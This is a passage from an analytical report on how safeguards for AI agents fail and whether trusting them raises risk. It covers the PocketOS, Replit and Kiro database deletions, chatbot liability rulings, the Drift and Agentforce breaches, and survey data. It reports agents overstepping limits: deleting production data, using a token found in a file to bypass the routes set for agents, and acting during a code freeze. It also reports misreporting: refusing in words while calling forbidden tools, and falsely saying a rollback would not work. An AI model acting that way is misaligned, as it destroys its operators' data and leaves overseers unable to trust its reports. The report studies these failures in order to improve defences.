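Railway closed this gap within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on May 1, announced that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. Railway attributed the change to the agent's deletion of a production database. It now also delays deleting the volumes' backups. Crane noticed the loss and alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have prevented nearly all of the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

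The other weaknesses have lasted longer. A reply on the forum, apparently from a member of Railway's staff, said that the company was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion couldn't take both. In December 2026, Railway's page on backups still warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups. By August, its guide to the database system Postgres had already explained more clearly that backups don't protect against deleting the volume itself and that customers need separate exports. Railway's *Public API* now warns that an account token can perform any action its owner can and that customers shouldn't share it. But Railway still offers tokens only by account, workspace and environment, so customers can't create one that can change domains but can't delete data.

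Railway also responded to a safeguard failure by making new claims about safeguards. In the title of his article, Abdelwahab claims that guardrails "fix" the problem. Railway has a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators block other team members from certain actions. When he wrote, it had one setting for creating public web addresses and another for opening a type of public network connection, but none for deletion.

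Abdelwahab recommended that agents use Railway's connection for AI tools instead of the raw API. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the tokens expire quickly and are not stored on disk. These are real improvements, but he added that because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That can be true only of an agent that stays within the connection. PocketOS's agent found an old token in a file and bypassed every route Railway had designed for agents, as Abdelwahab notes earlier in the article. A new agent could do the same with that token, though Railway would now keep the deleted volume for two days.

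### Replit's code freeze

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Replit's website lets people build and run software by describing what they want, and Lemkin was testing it and posting about it daily. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced text stating that it had run unauthorized commands, "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. Like the text Crane received, this explanation is plausible but does not show what happened inside the model.

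A conventional software team can enforce a code freeze by withdrawing everyone's permission to change the live system, so that an engineer who forgets about the freeze gets an error message. Lemkin's freeze shared its name with this control, which software teams trust, but it was only an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to write to the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is the more important measure because an agent working on the development copy cannot reach the live data. Lemkin also found that he could restore the database with Replit's rollback feature, although the agent had told him this wouldn't work. As in Crane's case, the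 data was recoverable when the customer believed it was gone.

There is little sign that a safeguard claim persuaded Lemkin to grant access he would otherwise have refused. He was running an experiment, and Replit supplied the agent and the database together, so using the product meant giving the agent access. The safeguard he relied on was his own instruction. The case is better evidence of a missing control than of the licensing effect. A customer might well have assumed that the separation Masad announced afterward was already in place.

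### Amazon's Kiro

Amazon was both vendor and deployer in a case that the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, had let the company's own programming agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to people the newspaper spoke to, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

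Amazon publicly disputed the story. It said the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in China, and that core services such as computing and storage kept running. It blamed user error in configuring access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

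Amazon's reply is persuasive that broad permissions were a cause, since neither Kiro nor the engineer could have deleted the environment if the engineer's role hadn't allowed it. But this doesn't show that the agent was incidental. Broad permissions are more dangerous with an agent that treats rebuilding a live system from nothing as an ordinary repair than with an engineer who would hesitate to do it. An access rule that had worked tolerably well for people may have become a serious weakness once an agent inherited it. Amazon's mention of the authorization prompt doesn't help its argument much, because the prompt evidently didn't prevent the deletion. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which is a check outside the agent.

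No public evidence shows that a claim about Kiro's safeguards led Amazon's engineers to give it this access. Amazon makes Kiro, and it says the permissions were a mistake, so by its account nobody deliberately decided to trust the agent with them. Of the three cases, this is the weakest evidence for the licensing effect, although the engineers may have trusted Kiro more because their own employer sold it with an approval prompt.

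### Assumed and actual coverage

| Case | Assumed safeguard | Actual coverage | Route the agent took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent | Advisory; the quoted ban on destructive actions concerned git | A web request to Railway |
| PocketOS | Cursor's approval prompt | Terminal commands, by default; PocketOS's settings are unknown | A terminal command, after reading the token without needing approval |
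| PocketOS | Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails" | Probably only what a customer's own hooks check for | A command that Cursor's sample hooks would have missed |
| PocketOS | Plan Mode | Only sessions in which it is on; unknown here | A command that changed data |
| PocketOS | A token for managing domains | No limit within the account | The same token, used to delete a volume |
| PocketOS | Railway's 48-hour undo | Deletions through the dashboard | A deletion through the API |
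| PocketOS | Railway's volume backups | Bad changes to data on a surviving volume | Deletion of the volume |
| Replit | A code freeze | Advisory; the agent could still write to the database | Commands run on the live database |
| Kiro | Authorization prompt and access controls | Permissions broader than Amazon expected | Deletion of a live environment, using an engineer's permissions |

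## Agents that deal with customers or handle money

The agents at PocketOS, Replit and Amazon did damage by running commands. An agent that serves customers can also do damage through what it writes, and many safeguards sold for such agents cover only its writing. A topic limit keeps the agent off subjects such as politics or a competitor's products. A toxicity filter blocks insults and threats. Grounding ties answers to the company's own documents, so that the agent quotes the real returns policy instead of inventing one.

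These guardrails can all work as intended while the agent refunds the wrong person. The message sent with the refund may be polite, on topic and consistent with the returns policy even if the customer isn't owed the money or the agent has picked the wrong account.

AWS sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails, which checks the text going into and out of a language model. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns customers who use only this filter that "Tool parameters pass through unchecked". Parameters are the details the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as the amount of a refund.

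### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a $48 lamp arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The shop's policy promises refunds for damaged goods. The agent looks up the order, calls the refund tool and, by mistake, enters $480. The shop has several checks in place:

| Check | What it examines | Words or transaction? | Would it stop the $480 refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
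| Filter on the customer's message | Topic, abuse, hidden instructions | Words | No, the message is a polite question about an order |
| AWS's sample check on tool calls | Text values in the call | Words | No, it skips an amount entered as a number |
| Rule at a gateway between the agent and its tools | The amount and who is asking | Transaction | No, the rule allows refunds under $500 |
| Payment system | The refund against the original payment | Transaction | Yes, the customer paid only $48 |
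| Filter on the agent's reply | Tone and agreement with the returns policy | Words | No, it runs after the refund |

AWS published the sample check to close the gap it had warned about. The code correctly runs just before a tool does, but it passes only text values to the filter, so a refund amount sent as a number would be skipped. An amount sent as text would still get through, because the filter checks for things like personal data and offensive content. A developer who copied only the sample would therefore have a guardrail on the refund tool that wouldn't catch a $480 refund issued in place of a $48 one. AWS does tell developers to begin with least-privilege access and validated business logic, and it suggests adding simple fixed checks alongside the filter.

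The gateway rule comes from a separate product that AWS released in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product enforces its rules by refusing anything that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds.

An enforced control applies a rule exactly as written, including any mistakes. AWS describes its example as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but one that allowed larger refunds than intended might not be.

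A limit on each refund also doesn't cap the total. An attacker who persuaded the agent to pay $499 in each of 40 conversations would collect $19,960 without breaking the rule. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget or require approval before a transfer. But these rules use the history of a single session, so the budget would reset with each new conversation. The shop would need another limit on the account that pays the refunds. The gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that found a payment key in a file, as PocketOS's agent found a Railway token, could bypass it.

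### Refusing in words, acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation also refuse to carry them out, as buyers might hope. They gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in fields such as finance and employment and tried to talk them into forbidden actions. They then looked for cases in which a model refused the request in its final message but had already tried to carry it out. In one example, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling tools to query patient records and export a document.

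Such cases occurred with all six models. Even when the instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorized, 219 cases remained. Anyone who read only the chat transcripts would have counted them as successful refusals, so a company also has to read the log of tool calls to know how its agent behaves. Cartagena and Teixeira also found that blocking forbidden calls didn't make the models attempt fewer of them. An enforced limit on refunds therefore has to work every time, since the agent may keep attempting refunds that exceed it.

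Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same kinds of harmful request, first in plain chat and then with tools available, including wire transfers and stock trades. A program marked a call as unsafe if, for instance, the model left a required approval blank. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The lowest figure was low partly because that model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

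These rates probably overstate the problem for a company buying a leading product today, because the models tested are well behind the current best. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Safety reminders in the instructions helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. A deployer can't assume that a reminder that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

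### What a company owes for its chatbot's words

Transaction controls can't stop an agent from promising a customer money, as Air Canada's chatbot did in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded completed trips. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

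In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that a company must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

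Air Canada's control over the money worked, since its staff refused a refund that the policy didn't allow, but the airline had to pay anyway because of what its chatbot had written. A grounding check that compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page might well have caught the contradiction, so conversation safeguards are useful against this kind of harm. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unknown whether a safeguard failed or the chatbot had none.

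*Moffatt* is an early ruling with little formal weight. One tribunal member decided a small claim that Air Canada defended poorly. The airline cited its terms of carriage without supplying the relevant part, so a better-prepared company might do better with a contractual argument.

A higher court reached a similar result in Germany in May 2026, when the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Its website chatbot, which could also book appointments, had told a user that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, forbids the company to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

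Aesthetify defended itself partly by claiming that a contractor had trained the chatbot exclusively on the company's own web pages and FAQs, none of which contained the false titles. If that is true, this safeguard, known as grounding, was in place and did not prevent the false answers. After the consumer organization complained, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The court treated the ease of this fix as proof that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot and could reasonably have prevented the false answers before launch. It also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, observing that the company would hardly have installed one if customers distrusted it. The judges did not decide whether the outcome would differ if a user had provoked the error with a leading question.

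The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the law there isn't settled. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports a related case in which Munich judges held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. That case was about a search engine's claims, not a company's dealings with its own customers.

American courts had apparently decided no similar case by June 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was partly at fault. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving toward holding companies "effectively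 strictly liable" for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took care. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Good safeguards might have helped a company defend that claim, but not necessarily the one against Aesthetify, because the Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

### The Drift tokens

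Some customer-facing agents cause losses without writing or doing anything wrong. Drift, an AI agent from the sales software company Salesloft, chats with visitors on companies' websites. Many companies had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce using OAuth tokens, which let one program access another without a person logging in each time.

In August 2025 a thief obtained those tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce customers for at least ten days. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) describes queries that retrieved user details, sales records and support cases, up to 10,000 cases at a time. The thief then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS and Snowflake. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Eight days later, Google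 advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised, whichever system it gave access to.

One of the researchers told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure covers only possible victims, so more companies may have connected Drift to Salesforce.

Salesloft failed to protect the OAuth tokens, and the thief who stole them didn't need to trick the chatbot. A topic limit, a toxicity filter or even perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. Multi-factor login didn't help either, because, as Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains, a stolen token gives lasting access without a password or a second login step.

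The companies' reviewers could have limited the damage by asking which records Drift's token could read and how long it would last. A chat agent that passes on sales inquiries has no obvious need to export 10,000 support cases. Narrower access did limit the theft from Google Workspace. The thief used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, but could not reach other accounts at the same companies. OpenAI's advice to give agents short-lived credentials for one resource at a time addresses this kind of theft far better than any check on the conversation.

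### A weakness in Agentforce

A month later, the security company Noma disclosed a weakness in Agentforce, the Salesforce platform behind Bobbi. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the weakness had a severity score of 9.4 and could have let attackers steal customer records through prompt injection. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had its fixes in place by September 8, 2025, about two weeks before the disclosure.

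Salesforce's main fix was to enforce a list of trusted web addresses, so that an agent can't send its output anywhere else. It also secured an expired web domain. In its alert to customers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The list limits what an attacker can do after getting control of the agent, so it doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack.

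Unlike in the Drift theft, the safeguards here applied but failed. Conversation filters are supposed to catch prompt injection, and the existing limits on where the agent could send data were too loose to protect it if the filters missed an attack. The repaired control can keep customer records from going to an untrusted website, but it doesn't limit what an agent does inside the company's own systems. Changing records and issuing refunds need separate limits, because an attacker who got control of an agent could still try to do either.

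### When the agent pays

A company that loses money through a purchasing or trading agent can often absorb the loss without disclosing it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. One small near miss became public in June 2026. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer whose chatbot offered to buy back a vehicle at a price the dealer then decided was too high. Whatever safeguards the chatbot had didn't stop it from offering that price. But it evidently couldn't complete the purchase, so a person at the dealership still had the final decision. If the dealer had also given the chatbot authority to pay, it might have been too late to revoke the offer.

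Banks, like Railway's system, may not take an agent's reasons into account. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using a shopping agent to lending someone a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorized, because the customer chose to lend the card. In banking, a payment is therefore "authorized" if the customer let the agent pay, even if the customer didn't want that particular purchase.

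Kiplinger's account relies heavily on Aaron Painter, the chief executive of Nametag, which sells identity checks and would benefit if agents had to verify themselves more often. Other sources are less definite. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky". But a federal appeals court has taken a similar view of access to websites. *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (PYMNTS, September 2026) reported that the court had held the person who directs an agent to a password-protected site responsible for the access.

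According to Kiplinger, American Express is currently the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. This protection reimburses customers for mistakes but doesn't make mistakes less likely. The offer is also described to consumers, so a business would have to check whether its own account terms include it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases made by agents, is closer to a safeguard, but it mainly helps after something has gone wrong. It keeps records that can show what information each party received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Those records could settle a dispute over whether a merchant displayed the right price, but according to the article's headline, they don't help when an agent buys something the customer didn't approve.

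Kiplinger's simplest suggestion, and the most useful one for a company, is to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. Suppose a purchasing agent makes 500 purchases a month and asks for confirmation 98% of the time, as the flagship version of GPT-5.6 did in OpenAI's test. It would skip confirmation about ten times a month. If the account holds $2,000, can't be overdrawn and doesn't refill automatically, those ten purchases can't cost more than $2,000 in total, and the bank doesn't have to judge whether any of them made sense. The company would still have to find the bad purchases and try to return them. The limit also covers only spending from that account, so the agent could still sign a contract, such as the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, that commits the company to paying far more later.

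## Whether organizations that trust their safeguards have more incidents

Finding out whether companies that trust their safeguards have more incidents requires comparing many companies, not just examining individual incidents. Several surveys from 2026 appear to make this comparison. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, had the most striking result. Organizations confident in their AI deployments reported incidents more than twice as often as the rest.

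### What the surveys asked

A research firm telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders at organizations with at least 500 employees in December 2025 for Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Of these leaders, 67% were confident in their AI deployment, and 72% of that confident group had had or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 33% of those who were neutral or not confident. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error for a random sample of this size would put the true difference between 26 and 52 percentage points.

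Teleport found a wider gap for access. The incident rate was 76% where AI systems had more access than they needed and 17% where they had only what the task required. Teleport probably formed these groups from a question about whether AI systems get more access than a person doing the same job. Seventy percent answered yes, and that split fits the overall incident rate of 59%. If the groups came from that question, the 17% group may include organizations that don't practice least privilege, since employees can have too much access as well. The survey also covered more than agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included incident detection and compliance automation, and the respondents were American.

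FusionAuth's *New Research Reveals the More Confident Organizations Are in Their AI Security* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 312 technology and security leaders. Among organizations that were "not so confident" in their AI security, 17% had a confirmed incident involving AI and identity (the accounts and credentials that control access), compared with 64% of the "very confident" and 84% of the "extremely confident".

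The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. So at least 61% were confident even though they didn't limit new agents in this way. Some of them may have reduced the access later, since 38% of the sample gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

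In the same sample, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. Confidence and incidents were both common, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. Only about 12 of EMA's 202 respondents weren't confident, which is too few to reliably compare their incident rate with that of the confident respondents.

Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Among organizations with a customer-facing agent in production, 74% answered yes. The rate was 81% among those that described their guardrails as fully mature, according to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026).

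Sinch's result for confidence was much weaker than Teleport's. Of the organizations that felt ready to deploy such agents, 75% had withdrawn one. Sinch concludes that rollback rates were about the same however ready organizations felt. But 90% of respondents felt ready, so their answers largely determine the overall average of 74%. If 90% of the organizations with live agents also felt ready, the rollback rate among the rest could be anywhere from about 55% to 75%, allowing for rounding.

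The Cloud Security Alliance came closest to asking about safeguards themselves. Of the 418 IT and security professionals who answered its online survey in January 2026, 66% reported having clear guardrails defining agents' boundaries, and 82% had discovered unknown agents. At least 48% therefore had both, and 41% of all respondents had discovered unknown agents several times. A company can't deliberately apply guardrails to agents it doesn't know it has, though the guardrails may have worked well on the known ones.

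None of these surveys measured the licensing effect. A security leader might be confident because of a vendor's brochure, a year without incidents, or careful testing by the company's own engineers. Teleport's question did not distinguish between these reasons.

Like Gravitee, the other sponsors sell remedies for the problems they report. Teleport sells access controls and found that access was the best predictor of incidents. FusionAuth lets customers run its identity software on their own machines and found fewer incidents among companies that do this (38%) than among those using a shared cloud service (83%). Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions.

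Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) presents satisfaction with communications infrastructure as the best predictor of success with AI. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction and confidence, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. That correlation doesn't measure success, and Sinch itself warns that confidence doesn't protect anyone from rollbacks. A sponsor's commercial interests may influence which comparisons it publishes, though they don't make the numbers false.

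### Whether trust leads to wider access

Trust could raise risk through risk compensation, if confident organizations give agents more access or check them less. Teleport's two main results fit this explanation: incidents were more common among confident organizations and among those that gave AI too much access. But Teleport hasn't published how much access the confident organizations gave, so it's unclear whether they gave more than the others.

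It is also unknown whether the confidence came before the incidents. In December 2025, Teleport asked about confidence and about past incidents. Some organizations may have had an incident, fixed the cause and then become confident. Others may have lost confidence because of an incident, which would make the link between confidence and incidents look weaker than it was.

The sponsors' publicity goes beyond their data. In its press release, Teleport (2026) suggested that confidence "may be making things worse", although its full report leaves the cause open. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* quotes a description of confidence as "a trap" that makes organizations stop looking for problems and let authorization checks lapse. That explanation is plausible, but the release gives no figures showing that confident organizations monitor their agents less.

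Research on individuals gives the idea some support. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners reported that trust in an agent, time pressure and the importance of the task all affect how closely they check it. Familiarity with the agent also affected which permissions they granted. The study didn't test whether a vendor's claims create that trust.

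*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that an added safeguard can coincide with weaker protection. In the experiment, 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another had a model review the actions. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

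The people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who judged every action. The rules were rarely the direct cause. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that got through. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected and so less careful. But Yan compared only complete systems, and the three differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish whether this explains the result.

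### Whether larger deployments explain the gap

An organization that runs many agents has more chances for something to go wrong. It may also be more confident in its safeguards, because it has more experience or because only a confident organization would have expanded so far. The number of agents could then explain why confidence and incidents occur together, even if neither causes the other.

Some of the sponsors' own explanations suggest the same. In *2026 Research*, an article for Teleport, Pitts (2026) suggests that confident organizations are more likely to have deployed complex agent workflows that they haven't properly secured. FusionAuth's chief executive, Brian Bell, argues that organizations that move faster feel more confident but also give attackers more to target. In Sinch's data on financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity made an organization twice as likely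 to be at the most advanced stage of deployment.

Deployment size alone could produce Teleport's result. Suppose 20% of organizations with small deployments have an incident and 80% of those with large ones do, regardless of confidence. Suppose also that 87% of confident organizations have large deployments, compared with 22% of the others.

| Per 100 organizations | Confident | Not confident or neutral |
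|---|---|---|
| Large deployments | 87 | 22 |
| Incidents among them, at 80% | 69.6 | 17.6 |
| Small deployments | 13 | 78 |
| Incidents among them, at 20% | 2.6 | 15.6 |
| Total with an incident | 72.2 | 33.2 |

The totals match Teleport's 72% and 33%, although confidence has no effect in the example, where confident and anxious organizations with small deployments are equally safe.

The rates of 20% and 80% could arise even if all the agents were equally safe. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, an organization with 22 agents has about a 20% chance of at least one incident, and an organization with 160 agents has about an 80% chance. Surveys that ask whether an organization has had any incident will therefore tend to make heavy users of agents look worse, even if each of their agents is no more dangerous.

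The example does need strong assumptions. The gap that size can produce between the two groups is

(incident rate in large deployments − rate in small ones) × (share of confident organizations that are large − share of the others that are large)

or 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 in the example, which is Teleport's 39 points. If large and small deployments differed by only 40 points, nearly every confident organization would have to be large and nearly every other one small. Size probably explains some of Teleport's gap, but it would have to be closely tied to both confidence and incidents to explain all of it.

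Size is a weaker explanation for the gap between 76% and 17% for access. With the same rates of 20% and 80%, the share of large deployments in the two groups would have to differ by 98 points to produce that gap. Hindsight is a more serious problem for that result. A security leader whose AI system has just deleted something is likely to conclude that it had too much access, while one with the same setup and no incident may consider the access reasonable.

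Teleport could check the effect of size by comparing confident and less confident organizations with similar numbers of agents, but its report doesn't. It does caution that financial services, which had an incident rate of 84%, isn't necessarily less secure than other industries and is more likely just further ahead in using AI. The same caution should apply to confident organizations.

### Whether better monitoring finds more failures

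An organization can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose 80% of organizations in both of Teleport's groups had an incident, and 90% of those in the confident group noticed it, compared with 41% of those in the other group. The survey would again show incident rates of about 72% and 33%, even though the groups were equally safe.

Sinch prefers this explanation for its own results. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* quotes Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, as saying, "Higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring and control, not weaker performance." Sinch also quotes him arguing, "If governance was the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less." These statements are hard to reconcile, because if better monitoring raises the rate among mature teams, their higher rate isn't evidence that governance fails to help. FusionAuth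 also acknowledges that organizations with mature security programs detect more, so less confident ones may be missing their incidents.

Many companies keep poor records of what their agents do. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that just over 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's previous 30 days of activity. Seven organizations most often learned from a customer or partner that an agent had exceeded its scope.

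But the same figures make monitoring a weaker explanation for the link between confidence and incidents. Since 94% of that sample were confident about their agents' access, at least 40% must have been confident but unable to produce the record easily, so confidence was not a reliable sign of good monitoring in this group. Monitoring is a better explanation for Sinch's finding about mature guardrails, because a company that has built thorough safeguards has probably also built monitoring.

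One way to tell whether confident organizations have more incidents or only detect more would be to count only failures that nobody could miss, such as a deleted production database. If they had more of those too, better monitoring couldn't be the main reason for the difference. The sponsors haven't published this comparison, and EMA's report doesn't divide incidents by type or severity.

### What counts as an incident

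The overall rates in these surveys look alike, and three of them are exactly 65%. But the sponsors counted different things:

| Survey | What counted | Overall rate | Related figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | An AI-related incident, confirmed or suspected | 59% | 35% confirmed |
| FusionAuth | A confirmed incident involving AI and identity | 65% | 88% including near misses |
| EMA for Cequence | An agent acting outside its scope, including near misses | 65% | 29% with measurable impact |
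| Sinch | Withdrawal of a live agent after a governance failure | 74% of those with live agents | 31% because of exposed personal data |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An incident related to AI agents | 65% | 61% reported exposed data |

FusionAuth's 65% excludes near misses, which make up most of EMA's 65%. Sinch's measure differs most from the others because withdrawing an agent is partly a use of safeguards. A company that shuts down an agent after one leaked address has used its controls, while a company that has never withdrawn one may be very safe or very careless. Sinch also asked whether organizations had "ever" withdrawn an agent, so those that started using agents earlier have had more time to do so.

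Definitions can also differ within a survey. In Sinch's survey, 77% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders. This eight-point gap is slightly larger than the seven-point gap between organizations with fully mature guardrails and the average. If technical leaders are also more likely to call their guardrails mature, part of the difference that Sinch attributes to maturity could come from who answered.

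Suspected incidents make Teleport's survey results even more uncertain. They made up 24% of all answers, or about 49 organizations, and Teleport hasn't published how many of those organizations were confident. If all 49 were, the rates of confirmed incidents would be about 36% for confident organizations and 33% for the rest. That split is improbable, but a confident organization with a formal process for reporting problems may record suspicions that another would ignore, so the gap in confirmed incidents could be considerably smaller than 39 points.

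Definitions, monitoring and size could together explain the gap, even if each accounts for only part of it, so it is quite possible that confidence has little or no effect on incidents. Confidence may also have a harmful effect, since none of these alternatives rules that out. The surveys establish only that confident organizations commonly have incidents, so a company's confidence is a poor reason to believe that its agents are safe.

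### A collection of cases without a total

Public reports avoid some of the problems of surveys because readers can examine what happened in each case. For the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They sorted the reports with a language model and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organization with no outside attacker involved.

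The collection shows that such harm is real and varied. Halamish and Tokarev count 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or destroyed code and 19 involving financial loss, including three bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops. A security reviewer could use these cases to work out what a credential might allow an agent to do.

These 188 incidents can't establish how likely any of this is, because nobody knows how many deployments they came from. The rate would be 9.4% if there were 2,000 deployments, but less than 0.01% if there were two million. The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. The collection has only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a steep rise, which coincided with much wider use of programming agents. If ten times as many companies were using agents, we would expect ten times as many incidents even if the risk per agent hadn't changed.

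The count of incidents is incomplete too. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains that an event enters a database only if someone detects, reports and records it, and that companies have little incentive to report. Halamish and Tokarev agree that many cases never become public. Their three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. They also write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway recovered it.

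Comparing these cases with similar deployments that had no incident could help test the effect of safeguard claims. Suppose a vendor's claim had helped justify access in 60% of the harmful cases. That would suggest a danger only if the share was lower among deployments without incidents. If the share was the same, it would show only that such claims are common. However, most public reports describe what the agent did but not why the organization gave it access.

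### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The most direct test would be to recruit people who approve access at work and show them realistic requests, such as one for an AI support agent that needs to issue refunds. Each request would have two versions, identical except that one included the vendor's page about its guardrails. Each reviewer would see one randomly chosen version, then approve the request, refuse it, or approve it with narrower permissions.

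If reviewers approved 50% of requests without the page and 60% with it, the ten-point difference would directly measure the licensing effect in that setting. A study would need about 385 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It would need more if each reviewer judged several requests, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Two further versions would make the results more useful. One would describe a safeguard irrelevant to the request, such as an abusive-language filter on an agent that pays refunds. If this raised approvals as much as a relevant safeguard did, reviewers would evidently not be checking whether the safeguard covers the request. The other would include test results from the buyer's own systems, to see whether reviewers give good evidence more weight than advertising.

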